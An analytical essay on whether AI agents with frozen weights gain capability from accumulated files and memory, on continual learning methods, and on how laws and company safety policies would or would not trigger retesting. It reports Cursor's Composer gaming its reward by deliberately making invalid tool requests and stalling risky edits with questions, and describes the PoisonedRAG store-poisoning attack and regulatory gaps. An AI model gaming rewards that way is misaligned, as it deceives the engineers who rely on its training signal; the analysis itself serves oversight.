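Gains can compound only if stored items help agents produce better items, which is a stronger requirement than helping them finish tasks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* provides the closest evidence. It tested agents built on five frontier models on machine learning tasks. One version of each agent kept its files and history between tasks, and the other started fresh each time.

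A quarter of the way through the time allowed, agents with experience led those without it by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline they led by 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Experience mainly helped agents reach a first working solution sooner, by about nine minutes for two of them. Once both versions of an agent had a working solution, the experienced one improved it no faster. When the researchers varied the time limit for one model on one set of tasks, the final advantage shrank as the limit grew, perhaps because agents without experience had time to rediscover what the experienced ones already knew.

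One pattern looks like compounding. On streams of artificial tasks that shared a hidden structure, agents that accumulated experience had a growing advantage over versions that did not. For four of the five models, the advantage was larger on every later task than on the first. However, neither version has any experience on the first task, so a larger advantage later may show only that experience helps. The streams were also only five tasks long.

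In another test, agents received written summaries of earlier experiments, either from the same stream or from an unrelated one. Both kinds improved the final results of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by similar amounts compared with no summaries. Much of the benefit is therefore probably elicitation, which does not grow as summaries accumulate.

The puzzle agents that Wu and colleagues traced mostly abandoned their scripts when a level changed, although gains from code could in principle compound, because programmers build new programs out of old ones. Only the runs with Claude Opus 5, the strongest model, reused any code from an earlier level, more often by copying a function into a new script than by calling the old one. Lenton and colleagues had an agent build a library of functions, but it also saved nothing on new puzzles.

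On this evidence, g is probably above zero but below d for most stores, which would put them in one of the first two columns of the table. I'm not very certain of this because the streams were so short.

Agents are most likely to raise g by improving how the store itself works, since a better search tool makes every existing item more useful at once.

### The frozen-novice argument

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), a different team from the one behind EvoLib, argue in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that stored notes cannot replace a kind of learning that requires changes to the model. By their definition, a store changes an agent's context but never its weights, so the agent can use what it has learned only if the harness supplies the right file. They compare this to a person who writes lessons in a diary and benefits from them only when she consults it.

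The next step is a theorem about new combinations of familiar ideas. Suppose that a field has k basic ideas, and that agents must answer questions about pairs of them. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the store contains worked examples for n of them. The agent gets the stored pairs right. On the others, the theorem assumes that its accuracy never exceeds some limit a, whichever examples it reads. Its overall accuracy is then at most

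n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

With 100 ideas there are 4,950 pairs. If the frozen model is 60% accurate on pairs with no stored example, a store of 1,000 examples raises overall accuracy to at most 68%, and reaching 90% takes at least 3,713 examples. With 200 ideas, reaching 90% takes at least 14,925, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of ideas. A model that can change its weights may instead learn the rule for combining ideas. The number of examples it needs then depends on how complicated the rule is, not on the number of pairs.

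The last step is the "frozen novice" claim, which draws on research into human expertise. In a 1981 study by Michelene Chi and colleagues, physics novices grouped problems by surface features, such as whether they involved a ramp, while experts grouped them by principle, such as conservation of energy. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that expertise comes from reorganizing knowledge, and that in people this requires physical changes in the brain. They conclude that an agent with frozen weights never reorganizes its knowledge in this way, however many cases it stores.

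Xu and colleagues concede that a system with a store may improve substantially, that a frozen model can work out abstract rules from its context, and that written rules or programs can generalize well when the harness supplies them. Their theorem sets no limit if the model's accuracy on unseen pairs already reaches the target. In the example above, raising that accuracy from 60% to 85% cuts the number of examples needed from 3,713 to 1,650, and at 90% the agent needs none. They have not run an experiment on frontier models with equal compute, and the comparisons they cite between retrieval and training favor different methods on different tasks.

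The definition matters less for a hold than it seems to, because it concerns what agents can do without their store. The July agents would have theirs, and an inspector measuring effective capability would have to include it. The theorem matters more, though it depends on what the store contains.

Executable tools weaken it considerably. Suppose the rule for combining two numbers is to add them and take the remainder after dividing by 97. There are 4,656 pairs of different whole numbers from 0 to 96, and a one-line program can compute the answer for every pair. An agent that worked out the rule from twenty examples and tested it by running the program would need to save only one file. But somebody still has to discover the rule, and a program for one rule rarely helps with the next. This fits the results on puzzles, where saved programs worked very well on familiar rules but barely helped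 with unfamiliar ones.

The theorem is also weaker for a model that reasons well from what it reads. In games whose rules they had to discover, Wu and colleagues' agents cleared at least 179 of 183 levels when they ran on Claude Opus 5, compared with 34 to 42 on a much smaller Qwen model. The runs also differed in their prompts and settings, so the model may not explain the whole gap. Still, a strong frozen model can evidently work out many unfamiliar rules. Such a model also has less to gain from a store. In the machine learning tasks, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best when starting afresh, and experience made their final results slightly worse on average.

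Xu and colleagues describe an experiment that would test their performance claim. Agents would encounter a field's ideas one at a time over many sessions, then answer questions that combine them. The experiment would compare agents that retrieve past cases, agents that retrieve written rules, agents whose weights change, and agents that combine these methods, all with the same experience and compute. If the agents with frozen weights consistently performed as well as those whose weights change, the claim would be false for that field.

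### The analogy with human culture

A more optimistic argument starts from human history. Human genes have changed little in the past 10,000 years, yet people have gone from stone tools to spacecraft by building on what earlier generations worked out. The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls this a ratchet, because improvements accumulate and seldom slip back. By analogy, a frozen model might gain a lot from a growing store of tools and knowledge.

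The anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model in 2004 of when the ratchet holds. In each generation, N learners copy the most skilled person they know. A typical copy falls short of the original by α, copies vary by an amount β, and the best of them sets the standard for the next generation. Average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

If α is seven times β, skill rises only in groups of more than about 616 learners, and smaller groups gradually lose skill. Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have given up some complex tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia, but other researchers dispute this explanation.

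Agents have one clear advantage in this model, because computers copy files exactly. Agents lose information only when they fail to find a file or misread it. They may have a disadvantage too, since a thousand agents with identical weights probably vary less in what they try than a thousand people do. Adding agents helps only slowly, because going from a thousand to a million only doubles ln N.

But the analogy fails in an important way, because people also learn within a lifetime. Genes are more like the method that trains a model than like its weights. Children spend many years absorbing their culture, which physically changes their brains, and a physicist who has mastered calculus doesn't have to look it up. In effect, each generation trains new weights on the latest version of the accumulated knowledge, which is exactly what freezing a model's weights prevents. A frozen agent is more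 like a capable adult who can no longer form lasting memories but keeps excellent notes. Human history is therefore much better evidence about what accumulated knowledge does for learners who change than about what it does for a model with frozen weights.

### Learning curves in firms

Factory production is a comparison on a more useful timescale. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. At that rate, a job that took ten hours would take eight after one doubling and 6.4 after two. Many other industries have since shown similar curves, with different rates. Gains on these curves never quite stop, but each doubling takes twice as much additional production as the one before.

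Firms also lose know-how over time. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated that the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War lost roughly a quarter of their accumulated know-how every month. Peter Thompson later used better records and put the loss at only about 4% to 6% a month. In the stock model with r = 100 and g = 0, a loss of 25% a month gives a ceiling of 400 items, and a loss of 5% gives 2,000.

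Neither figure applies directly to a model with frozen weights. Shipyards lost know-how partly because experienced workers left, whereas stored files remain. But much of a factory's improvement comes from workers getting better with practice, which a frozen model cannot do, and some comes from new equipment, which is closer to improving a harness. Wright's curve therefore probably overstates how much stored files alone could help with each job.

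Agents also gain experience much faster than factories. American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships during the whole war, while the laboratory's 1,000 agents would finish 3,000 sessions on the first day. At that pace, their total experience would double about seven and a half times over the rest of the first six months, but only about four more times by the end of the tenth year. If each doubling cut the cost of a job by 20%, as in Wright's factories, the cost would fall by about 81% in the first six months and by about 62% of what remained over the next nine and a half years.

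## Where stored memory ends and continual learning begins

Researchers have tried for decades to build AI models that improve with practice, a goal they call continual learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, uses the term narrowly, to mean that a model's weights keep updating from what happens after deployment. In the broad sense, a system learns continually if experience changes how it behaves later. The laboratory's July agent fits the broad sense because it reads files that earlier agents wrote.

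Stored memory can look like continual learning to a user. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) explains that Claude remembers details such as a user's name by keeping them in a separate database and looking them up.

### Why new training damages old abilities

The main obstacle to the narrow kind is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes, as a model with only two weights can show. The model multiplies each of its two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. Training on task A has set both weights to 1, so the model correctly answers 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1. Task B requires the answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training on B alone raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1. The model now gets B right but answers 4 on task A. Weights of 3 and −1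 would get both right, but training on B alone doesn't lead to them.

Researchers mostly use three kinds of remedy, according to IBM. Replay mixes old examples in with the new ones, which would lead the toy model to weights of 3 and −1. Regularization limits changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. In the toy model, it would stop the first weight somewhere between 1 and 3, leaving both answers somewhat wrong, though a large model has far more ways to fit both tasks. The third remedy adds capacity, such as an extra weight that switches on only for task B, but then something has to identify the current task.

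Experts disagree about how close anyone is to a solution. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He also co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience, so he has a stake in being right. But *Denser neq Better* (2026) tested a popular method in which a model learns from its own outputs, guided by a better-informed copy of itself. The model specialized faster but still forgot, and its performance could collapse on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

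Even if forgetting were solved, there would be other reasons to freeze weights, such as the need to test a specific version. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says that companies rely on static weights to build trust, because a model that worked yesterday should work today. Transformer notes that if every chat updated the model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk, adds that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single model that doesn't change. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel says that many proposed regulations require checks between training and deployment, but a model that updates every day has no gap between the two.

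### A scale from text to weights

Several arrangements fall between an ordinary text file and a fully retrained model, and they store a lesson in different places. Suppose an agent has just learned that the laboratory's queue silently drops any job longer than 24 hours.

The simplest arrangement is a longer context. The session continues, so the model can still read the morning's error message in the afternoon. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about 2 million tokens, roughly 25 novels. But a model may not use all the text it can hold. Xu and colleagues, who made the frozen-novice argument, cite research in which models with room for 128,000 tokens made effective use of only about 20,000.

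The agent can use the lesson in later sessions if a search retrieves its written note about the 24-hour limit.

A small trained retriever, such as the router in Memento-Skills, improves search. It could learn that "my job vanished" and "the queue has a time limit" are related, although they share no important words. Xu and colleagues treat learned retrieval as a boundary case. In their view, a fixed search method only changes what the model reads, while a selection method that keeps updating from experience is itself a lasting form of learning.

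Trained prompt vectors go a step further. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers before processing it. Developers can put extra lists, perhaps 20, in front of each input and train only those, leaving the model's weights unchanged. If each list has 4,096 numbers, training sets 81,920 numbers in total. The added lists work like a written instruction, but they usually don't correspond to any words, so people can't read them.

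Adapters change the calculation inside the model. The best-known kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each large table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

new weights = W + A × B

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If A has only 8 columns and B only 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer, and training adjusts only those. Transformer compares an adapter to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work well for changing recipes but could hardly turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

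Adapters also let many customers share one base model. Patel points out that a set of weights runs efficiently only when it handles thousands of requests at once, more than 2,400 by his rough calculation for DeepSeek V3. If personal learning required a separate full set of weights for each customer, one person running a private copy might pay 100 times as much for the same computing. Large organizations could much more easily afford their own versions.

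In the next arrangement, memory modules update while the model runs. Google's Titans design put a small module of this kind, whose weights changed in response to surprising input, next to a frozen core. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Nested Learning*. They observe that an ordinary language model's handling of the context changes with every token, while the weights that hold its long-term knowledge never change as it runs. They propose adding modules that update at a range of speeds in between, and treat each as a small learning problem nested inside a larger one.

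Their prototype is called Hope. Its fast modules adapt at once but soon lose what they learned, while its slower ones keep knowledge for longer. Because the modules overlap, Hope can partly recover what a fast one has lost. *HOPE*, a small unofficial reproduction with 30.6 million weights, processes text in chunks and updates its three levels of memory after every chunk, every second chunk and every fourth chunk, respectively. An agent built this way might learn the 24-hour limit just by working with the queue. Whether it retains the limit the next day depends on whether the operator saves the changed weights or resets them.

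Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, report that Hope predicted text better than a standard model and found planted facts in long documents better than several alternatives did. Goodhart thinks the results do not settle the problem of forgetting, although they suggest that making updates at several speeds reduces it. Hope is a research prototype, so the results can't show whether its design would work in a frontier model.

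### Retraining on what users do

At the far end of the scale, a company retrains the whole model on records of its use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with Tab, a model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and each suggestion a user accepts or rejects becomes training data. At the time of Cursor's post, releasing a new version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor says most other providers release a model only every few months.

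*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar process for Cursor's coding agent, Composer. The team collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into a reward signal, and calculates how to adjust all the weights. They then test the new version for lost abilities and release it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours.

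The retrained model did modestly better in a comparison on live users. Its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But it also learned ways to avoid penalties. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer made an invalid tool request, so the model learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers corrected the reward in both cases. A memory store can also accumulate bad advice, but a person could find the file that contains it.

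Each of these versions is frozen between releases, so Cursor differs from a company that trains a new model every year mainly in pace. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning* distinguishes three practices that are often confused. In continuous training, a schedule or a drop in performance triggers a new training run, which produces an identifiable version for testing. In online learning, the model updates a little with each new observation. In continual learning, the same model learns a sequence of things while trying to retain the earlier ones. Cursor's cycle produces identifiable versions, as continuous training does, and is nearly as fast as online learning.

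Other companies now sell this kind of retraining. Inc. Russia reports that the startup Trajectory has opened its platform to the public. Clients connect it to an openly available model and to their own software, and it retrains the model on feedback from their work. Its customers include Harvey, which uses it to teach models to analyze contracts. So the narrow kind of continual learning is already in commercial use, at least for particular products and jobs.

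### Turning a store into weights

Training can also move a lesson from stored files into the weights, so that the model behaves as if it had read the files. This saves the compute that agents spend finding and rereading the same advice on every job.

In *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with an image generator. They built an agent that turns a user's request into a better prompt, checks the resulting picture and tries again. As it worked, the agent collected lessons and combined them into skill files on writing prompts. For example, if a user asked for the drink at a Japanese tea ceremony, the agent might send the generator a description of a ceramic bowl of frothy green tea.

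The researchers ran the agent with its best set of skills over a batch of training requests and saved each request with the prompt that the agent had settled on. They then trained the generator to do without the prompt. An image generator of this kind starts from random noise and refines it in steps, predicting at each step how the picture should change. The researchers used two copies. The student saw only the user's request, and the teacher saw the request and the agent's prompt. At each step of the student's picture, both copies made a prediction, and the training reduced the average of

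(student's prediction − teacher's prediction)²

The student learned to draw as if someone had already improved its instructions. The changes were stored in an adapter. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks.

| | Original generator | Generator after training |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 60.5 | 65.1 |
| With the agent but no skill files | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| With the agent and skill files | 81.8 | 84.2 |

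The skill files had added about 2.5 points to the original system. After training, the system scored slightly higher without any skill files than the original had with them, so Wang and colleagues deleted the old files and let the agent write new ones. The new files added another 1.8 points on average but lowered the score on one of the four benchmarks.

As a control, the researchers gave the teacher prompts from other requests, and the generator's score rose only to 61.1, so the gain depended on the content of the prompts. But the generator alone recovered only about a fifth of the full agent's advantage over it, most of which came from the agent's planning, checking and retrying. The saved prompts also reflected the agent's general skill at writing prompts, so not all of the transferred gain came from accumulated experience. The result is also for an image generator and may not carry over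 to a language model doing research.

When a hold ends, a laboratory could still use the same procedure, running its agents with their accumulated store on thousands of tasks, keeping the best results, and training a new model to produce similar results without the files. The hold would have stopped training but not the collection of training data. Records of the agents' sessions might be even more useful for training than the files, since they show what the agents tried and what happened. Patel argues that the most valuable information for training appears only when people use a model for real work, and he calls it a waste that laboratories do not learn from the 30% to 50% of their computing that goes to running models. During a hold, that share would presumably be much higher. Capability could rise abruptly in the weeks after a hold, by more than tests of the frozen system with its store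 had suggested.

Training on a store would also carry its flaws into the weights. Xu and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG, an attack in which planting five texts per question in a store of millions made a system give the attacker's answer 90% of the time. People can delete the planted texts once they find them, but if a model has already trained on them, the damage may be harder to locate and may affect everyone who uses the model. Xu and colleagues therefore want developers to record where each lesson came from, keep earlier versions of the weights, and block an update if tests show that old abilities or security have worsened.

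### Do agents need weight updates at all?

Some people expect files and long contexts to be enough, a view Patel sets out and then questions in his June essay. Companies are training models on millions of tasks with checkable results, which should teach general habits such as recovering from mistakes and working through ambiguity. This training is much less efficient than human learning, but a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. People often say a new employee takes six months to become useful. If a model could hold six months of experience in its context and learn from it well, nobody would need to update its weights.

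Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted by Transformer, calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that distracts clever people from scaling up existing systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models at essentially their current level would transform the world even without it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects ordinary notes to accomplish a lot as models get better at using them. Earlier models tended to mention notes when they were irrelevant. Its author finds that the recent model Kimi K2.5 still does this, while Claude ignores an irrelevant note.

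The first of Patel's several reasons for doubt is that many skills can't be practiced at scale. A company can have a thousand agents attempt the same programming task in identical copies of the software and learn from which attempts succeed, but it cannot have a thousand agents found the same business or argue the same court case, and the result may take years. He thinks this explains why models have been slower to learn to operate ordinary websites than to write code, since a store like Amazon would block a thousand bots practicing at its checkout. Models have to learn such skills from a small amount of real experience, which current training uses badly.

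Patel also doubts that skill on short tasks will carry over to very long ones. He quotes a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model may get worse if a company trains it on short contexts and then runs it on long ones, though Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark. His last reason is that a context can't keep growing as a system learns from more users. People compress what they learn, and he thinks this helps them generalize.

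In August, Patel added an analogy. A beginner tries to play the saxophone, writes down what she learned and leaves. The next beginner reads the notes, tries to play and adds to them. Patel argues that no matter how many students do this, no set of notes will enable the last one to play well on the first attempt.

That argument is persuasive for skills that nobody can put into words, but it only partly fits a frozen model. The model isn't a beginner at most of the work it does, and an experienced clarinetist might get a great deal from the same notes. Agents can also leave working programs, which run no matter how little the next agent has practiced. The best experimental evidence for Patel so far comes from the small Qwen model, which improved much more on puzzles with new rules when researchers trained its weights than when they gave it another model's files.

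The optimistic view is weaker still under a hold. It relies on contexts becoming much longer and on models learning to use them well, and both have so far come mainly from new designs and training. A hold that froze the weights would largely stop that progress. Agents would keep whatever ability to use long contexts they had on the first day, and their stores would have to compensate for the lack of improvement.

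People at Anthropic have been more hopeful about weight updates than Patel has. According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was not as difficult as it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues that weight-based learning may be closer than people assume. With three months of 2026 left, Cursor and Trajectory have shown that frequent retraining works for particular products, but neither has shown that a general frontier model can learn one job after another from its own work and keep its other abilities. Patel was still describing continual learning as a future development in August 2026, and Xu and colleagues consider reliable updating at frontier scale unsolved.

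### Which differences are of kind and which of degree

The cases on the scale differ in whether people can read what the system learned, whether they can remove it, whether they can copy it to another model, and whether it changes the system's behavior when the harness retrieves nothing.

| Where the lesson is | Readable | Removable | Copyable to another model | Works with nothing retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
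| Longer context | Yes | Yes, by ending the session | Yes, as text | No |
| Text store | Yes | Yes, item by item | Yes | No |
| Trained retriever | The notes are, the way it chooses is not | Yes, by restoring the old retriever | Usually | No |
| Prompt vectors | No | Yes, as a whole | Generally not | Yes, while attached |
| Adapter | No | Yes, as a whole | Only to the same base model | Yes, while attached |
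| Self-updating memory | No | Yes, by restoring an earlier state | Generally not | Yes |
| Retraining on logs | No | Only by returning to an earlier version | Not directly | Yes |

An operator who has kept the right backup can remove what a system has learned in every case, but the smallest piece they can remove gets larger from text stores to adapters to retrained models. In a text store, someone can delete the sentence about the 24-hour limit and keep everything else. Removing an adapter discards all of its lessons at once, and returning to an earlier version of a retrained model loses everything it has learned since. Text can also be hard to clean up, because agents may have merged the sentence into other files or written a script that depends on it.

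Lessons also vary in how easily they can be copied between models. Text is the easiest to move. Mistral, for example, did better with the memory store Claude Sonnet had built than with its own. An adapter fits only the model it was trained for, but a laboratory can still spread lessons held in weights by training a second model on the first one's outputs or on the logs the first one learned from, though this takes more work.

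Readability is closer to a difference in kind between stored memory and trained weights. A person can open a skill file and find the 24-hour limit, but nobody can find it by reading the 65,536 numbers in an adapter. In practice this advantage shrinks as a store grows, because no one will read every file that billions of agents write. A long program can also be almost as hard to understand as a table of weights.

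Stored memory differs most clearly from continual learning in whether a lesson still works when the harness retrieves nothing. If an inspector switches off the July agent's store, including any files that load automatically, the result is the January agent. If the model has been retrained, switching off its store leaves the retraining in place, and the inspector would need a copy of the January weights to recover the January agent. Prompt vectors and adapters fall in between, because they act on every task without any search but an operator can quickly detach them. An adapter can no longer be detached if a developer merges it into the main weights and keeps no copy of either.

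## What current laws, company policies and pauses cover

Suppose the laboratory released its model to the public on 1 January, after the model passed every safety test required by law and by the laboratory's own policy. By 1 July, its agents have written several thousand files and do better on the inspector's exam, though the model's weights have not changed. None of the main laws on frontier AI mentions skill files or agents' notes, so whether anyone must test the system again depends on how each law's wording applies to these changes. Goemans and colleagues observe that the rules in the European Union, California and New York focus on developers' decisions to build and release models. The laboratory has made no such decision since 1 January.

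### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks from its development, release and use, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft. Because the duty to assess risk covers use, a laboratory that knew its frozen model had become much better at hacking could hardly leave the change out of its assessment. But the Act sets no date or event that requires the laboratory to check for such a change.

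The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Accumulating tools, memory or knowledge bases doesn't add to that total, so a model just below the threshold stays below it however good those resources become. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex that include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A large library of working code might strengthen the case for designation, but the Commission would have to know about it.

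In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The general test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. As a rough indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Running agents on that model for six months would not count toward the threshold, however much compute it used, because none of that compute trains the model. If the company then trained the model on its agents' records, the compute used to generate those records could count as compute spent on synthetic training data.

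The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet the Act's duties, comes much closer to covering accumulation. A company that signs it gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why the risk is acceptable. The company must update the report if it has good reason to think the explanation no longer holds. Examples include a material change in capability from further training, additional tools or more compute at run time, and a material change in how the model is used or built into other systems. Scripts that agents write for each other are tools in the ordinary sense. A list of failed experiments isn't, but it could still require an update if it made the system much more capable.

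A company also has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. An engineer who compared only the weights could miss a change, so he would have to test the model with its accumulated tools, memory and knowledge bases.

The EU rules also have a gap for internal use. According to the Act's preamble, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A laboratory that never released its model could therefore argue that its research agents fall outside the rules. In the example, the model is on the market, so the duties apply, but the July store is private and no customer uses it.

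### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. A developer has to publish a report on each new frontier model, or "substantially modified" version of an old one, before or when it releases the model. Larger developers have to include their assessments of catastrophic risk.

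The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to explain in a published framework how they decide when a modification is substantial. A company could count a large new store of tools or memory, but the more natural reading is that the model itself has to change. The requirement also applies only when a developer makes a model available to others, so agents working inside the laboratory would not trigger it.

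SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. The summaries are due whether or not anyone has noticed a change, which makes this requirement more useful for a slowly growing store of tools and memory than a rule about modified models. However, a company could presumably keep submitting summaries based on old tests, because the law doesn't specify what a new assessment has to include.

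New York lawmakers amended their RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to follow California's law closely, so the same doubt about modified models seems likely to arise there. Both states also require developers to report serious safety incidents. The reporting requirement would apply to a frozen model whose store had made it dangerous, but only after an incident had occurred.

Companies often write one document to satisfy several of these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the California law and the EU Code, and serves as the public summary that the Code requires. OpenAI still defines its approach to the most serious risks in a separate policy, the Preparedness Framework. Companies' own policies matter a great deal because the laws leave so much for developers to decide.

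### Anthropic's six-month clock

Anthropic's safety policy used to set an unusually clear trigger for testing models. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to test a new or existing model thoroughly if its effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with better algorithms, had grown fourfold since the last such test. It also required this once "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it had no good way to measure how much those methods had helped.

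Testing every six months is a crude rule, but it works well for accumulated tools, memory and knowledge bases. If Anthropic had tested a frozen model thoroughly on 1 January, the next test would have been due on 1 July even if nobody had noticed any improvement. It is debatable whether files written by agents are an "elicitation method", but the answer would seldom matter under a calendar rule.

It is less clear what the July test would have included. The policy required testers to match the efforts of likely adversaries. A thief who copied the weights wouldn't have the laboratory's store, so testers could reasonably leave it out when measuring how much the model would help him build a weapon. They would need to include it when testing whether the model could automate AI research, since Anthropic's own agents would be using it.

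In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because teams were rushing to finish tests instead of improving them. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had seriously underestimated its models, but a retest is of little use if testers get less out of a model than its users do.

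### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic dropped this trigger when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, provides for a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released models and some internal ones, including any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A frozen model used to run thousands of research agents would therefore be covered for as long as the work continued.

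A Risk Report has to describe the evidence about each model's capabilities, including test results, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. But the policy doesn't expressly require Anthropic to repeat its tests on an old model, or to run them with the files that agents have written since the earlier tests. A report could therefore describe current safeguards but rely on capability tests run before those files existed.

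A report can also be up to 30 days out of date when it is published. One published on 1 January might cover events only up to 2 December. If agents greatly improved their store on 3 December, the public might not learn of it until the next report on 1 July, almost seven months later.

Anthropic also has to publish an extra analysis between reports when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, or when it finds that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model already analyzed. Read literally, the second condition can't apply to the July agent, because its model has already been analyzed and can't pose risks greater than its own. A looser reading would compare the current risk with the risk described in the last report. The policy leaves such judgment calls to the Responsible Scaling Officer,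 an Anthropic employee.

Accumulation might also bring Anthropic to its threshold for automated research. One of the two ways to meet that threshold is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Suppose agents could do all of this work in January, but at eight times the cost of the staff. If their files halved that cost by July, the agents would cost four times as much as the staff, and the threshold would be met with no change to the weights.

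The other way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, a combined factor of 9. Doubling the speed would mean a factor of 81 in one year. A hold would make this very unlikely, because developers would not be training new frontier models. A change in July 2026 narrowed the condition further. If overall progress is steady or slowing, Anthropic doesn't consider the threshold met, even if AI tools have made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be.

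In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing in which the company based this decision "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In a document dated a day earlier, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Anthropic is therefore willing to look beyond the tests of any one model, but it was considering future models and has not applied the same reasoning to an old model with a growing store of tools and knowledge.

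Crossing the threshold has weaker consequences than under the old policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare the current policy with the earlier one, which committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards weren't adequate. Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if it has a clear lead over competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all of its close competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. It also reserves the right to pause in other cases.

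Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Nathan Calvin's claim that the separate framework Anthropic uses for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployments. If Calvin is right, that framework would do little about a store of tools, memory or knowledge that only Anthropic's own agents use.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers whole systems more explicitly than Anthropic's policy does. It applies to "any agentic system (including significant agents deployed only internally)" that substantially advances the frontier of capability, and to any existing model whose deployment conditions change so much that OpenAI's earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples of such changes are allowing users to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features.

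A shared memory for thousands of agents would surely be a significant new feature when engineers switched it on. It is harder to say when the files that accumulate in it amount to one. In the earlier example, the store added 8 points to the exam score in six months, or about 0.04 points a day. The framework applies to a "new or updated deployment", and the laboratory would not have made an important update on any particular day. OpenAI leaves unclear cases to an internal Safety Advisory Group, but someone has to notice the gradual change before the group can consider it.

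If OpenAI retested the system, it would probably have to include the store, because its tests are supposed to use the best scaffolds available at the time. It promises to watch for better elicitation methods and reassess its tests as needed, but sets no timetable.

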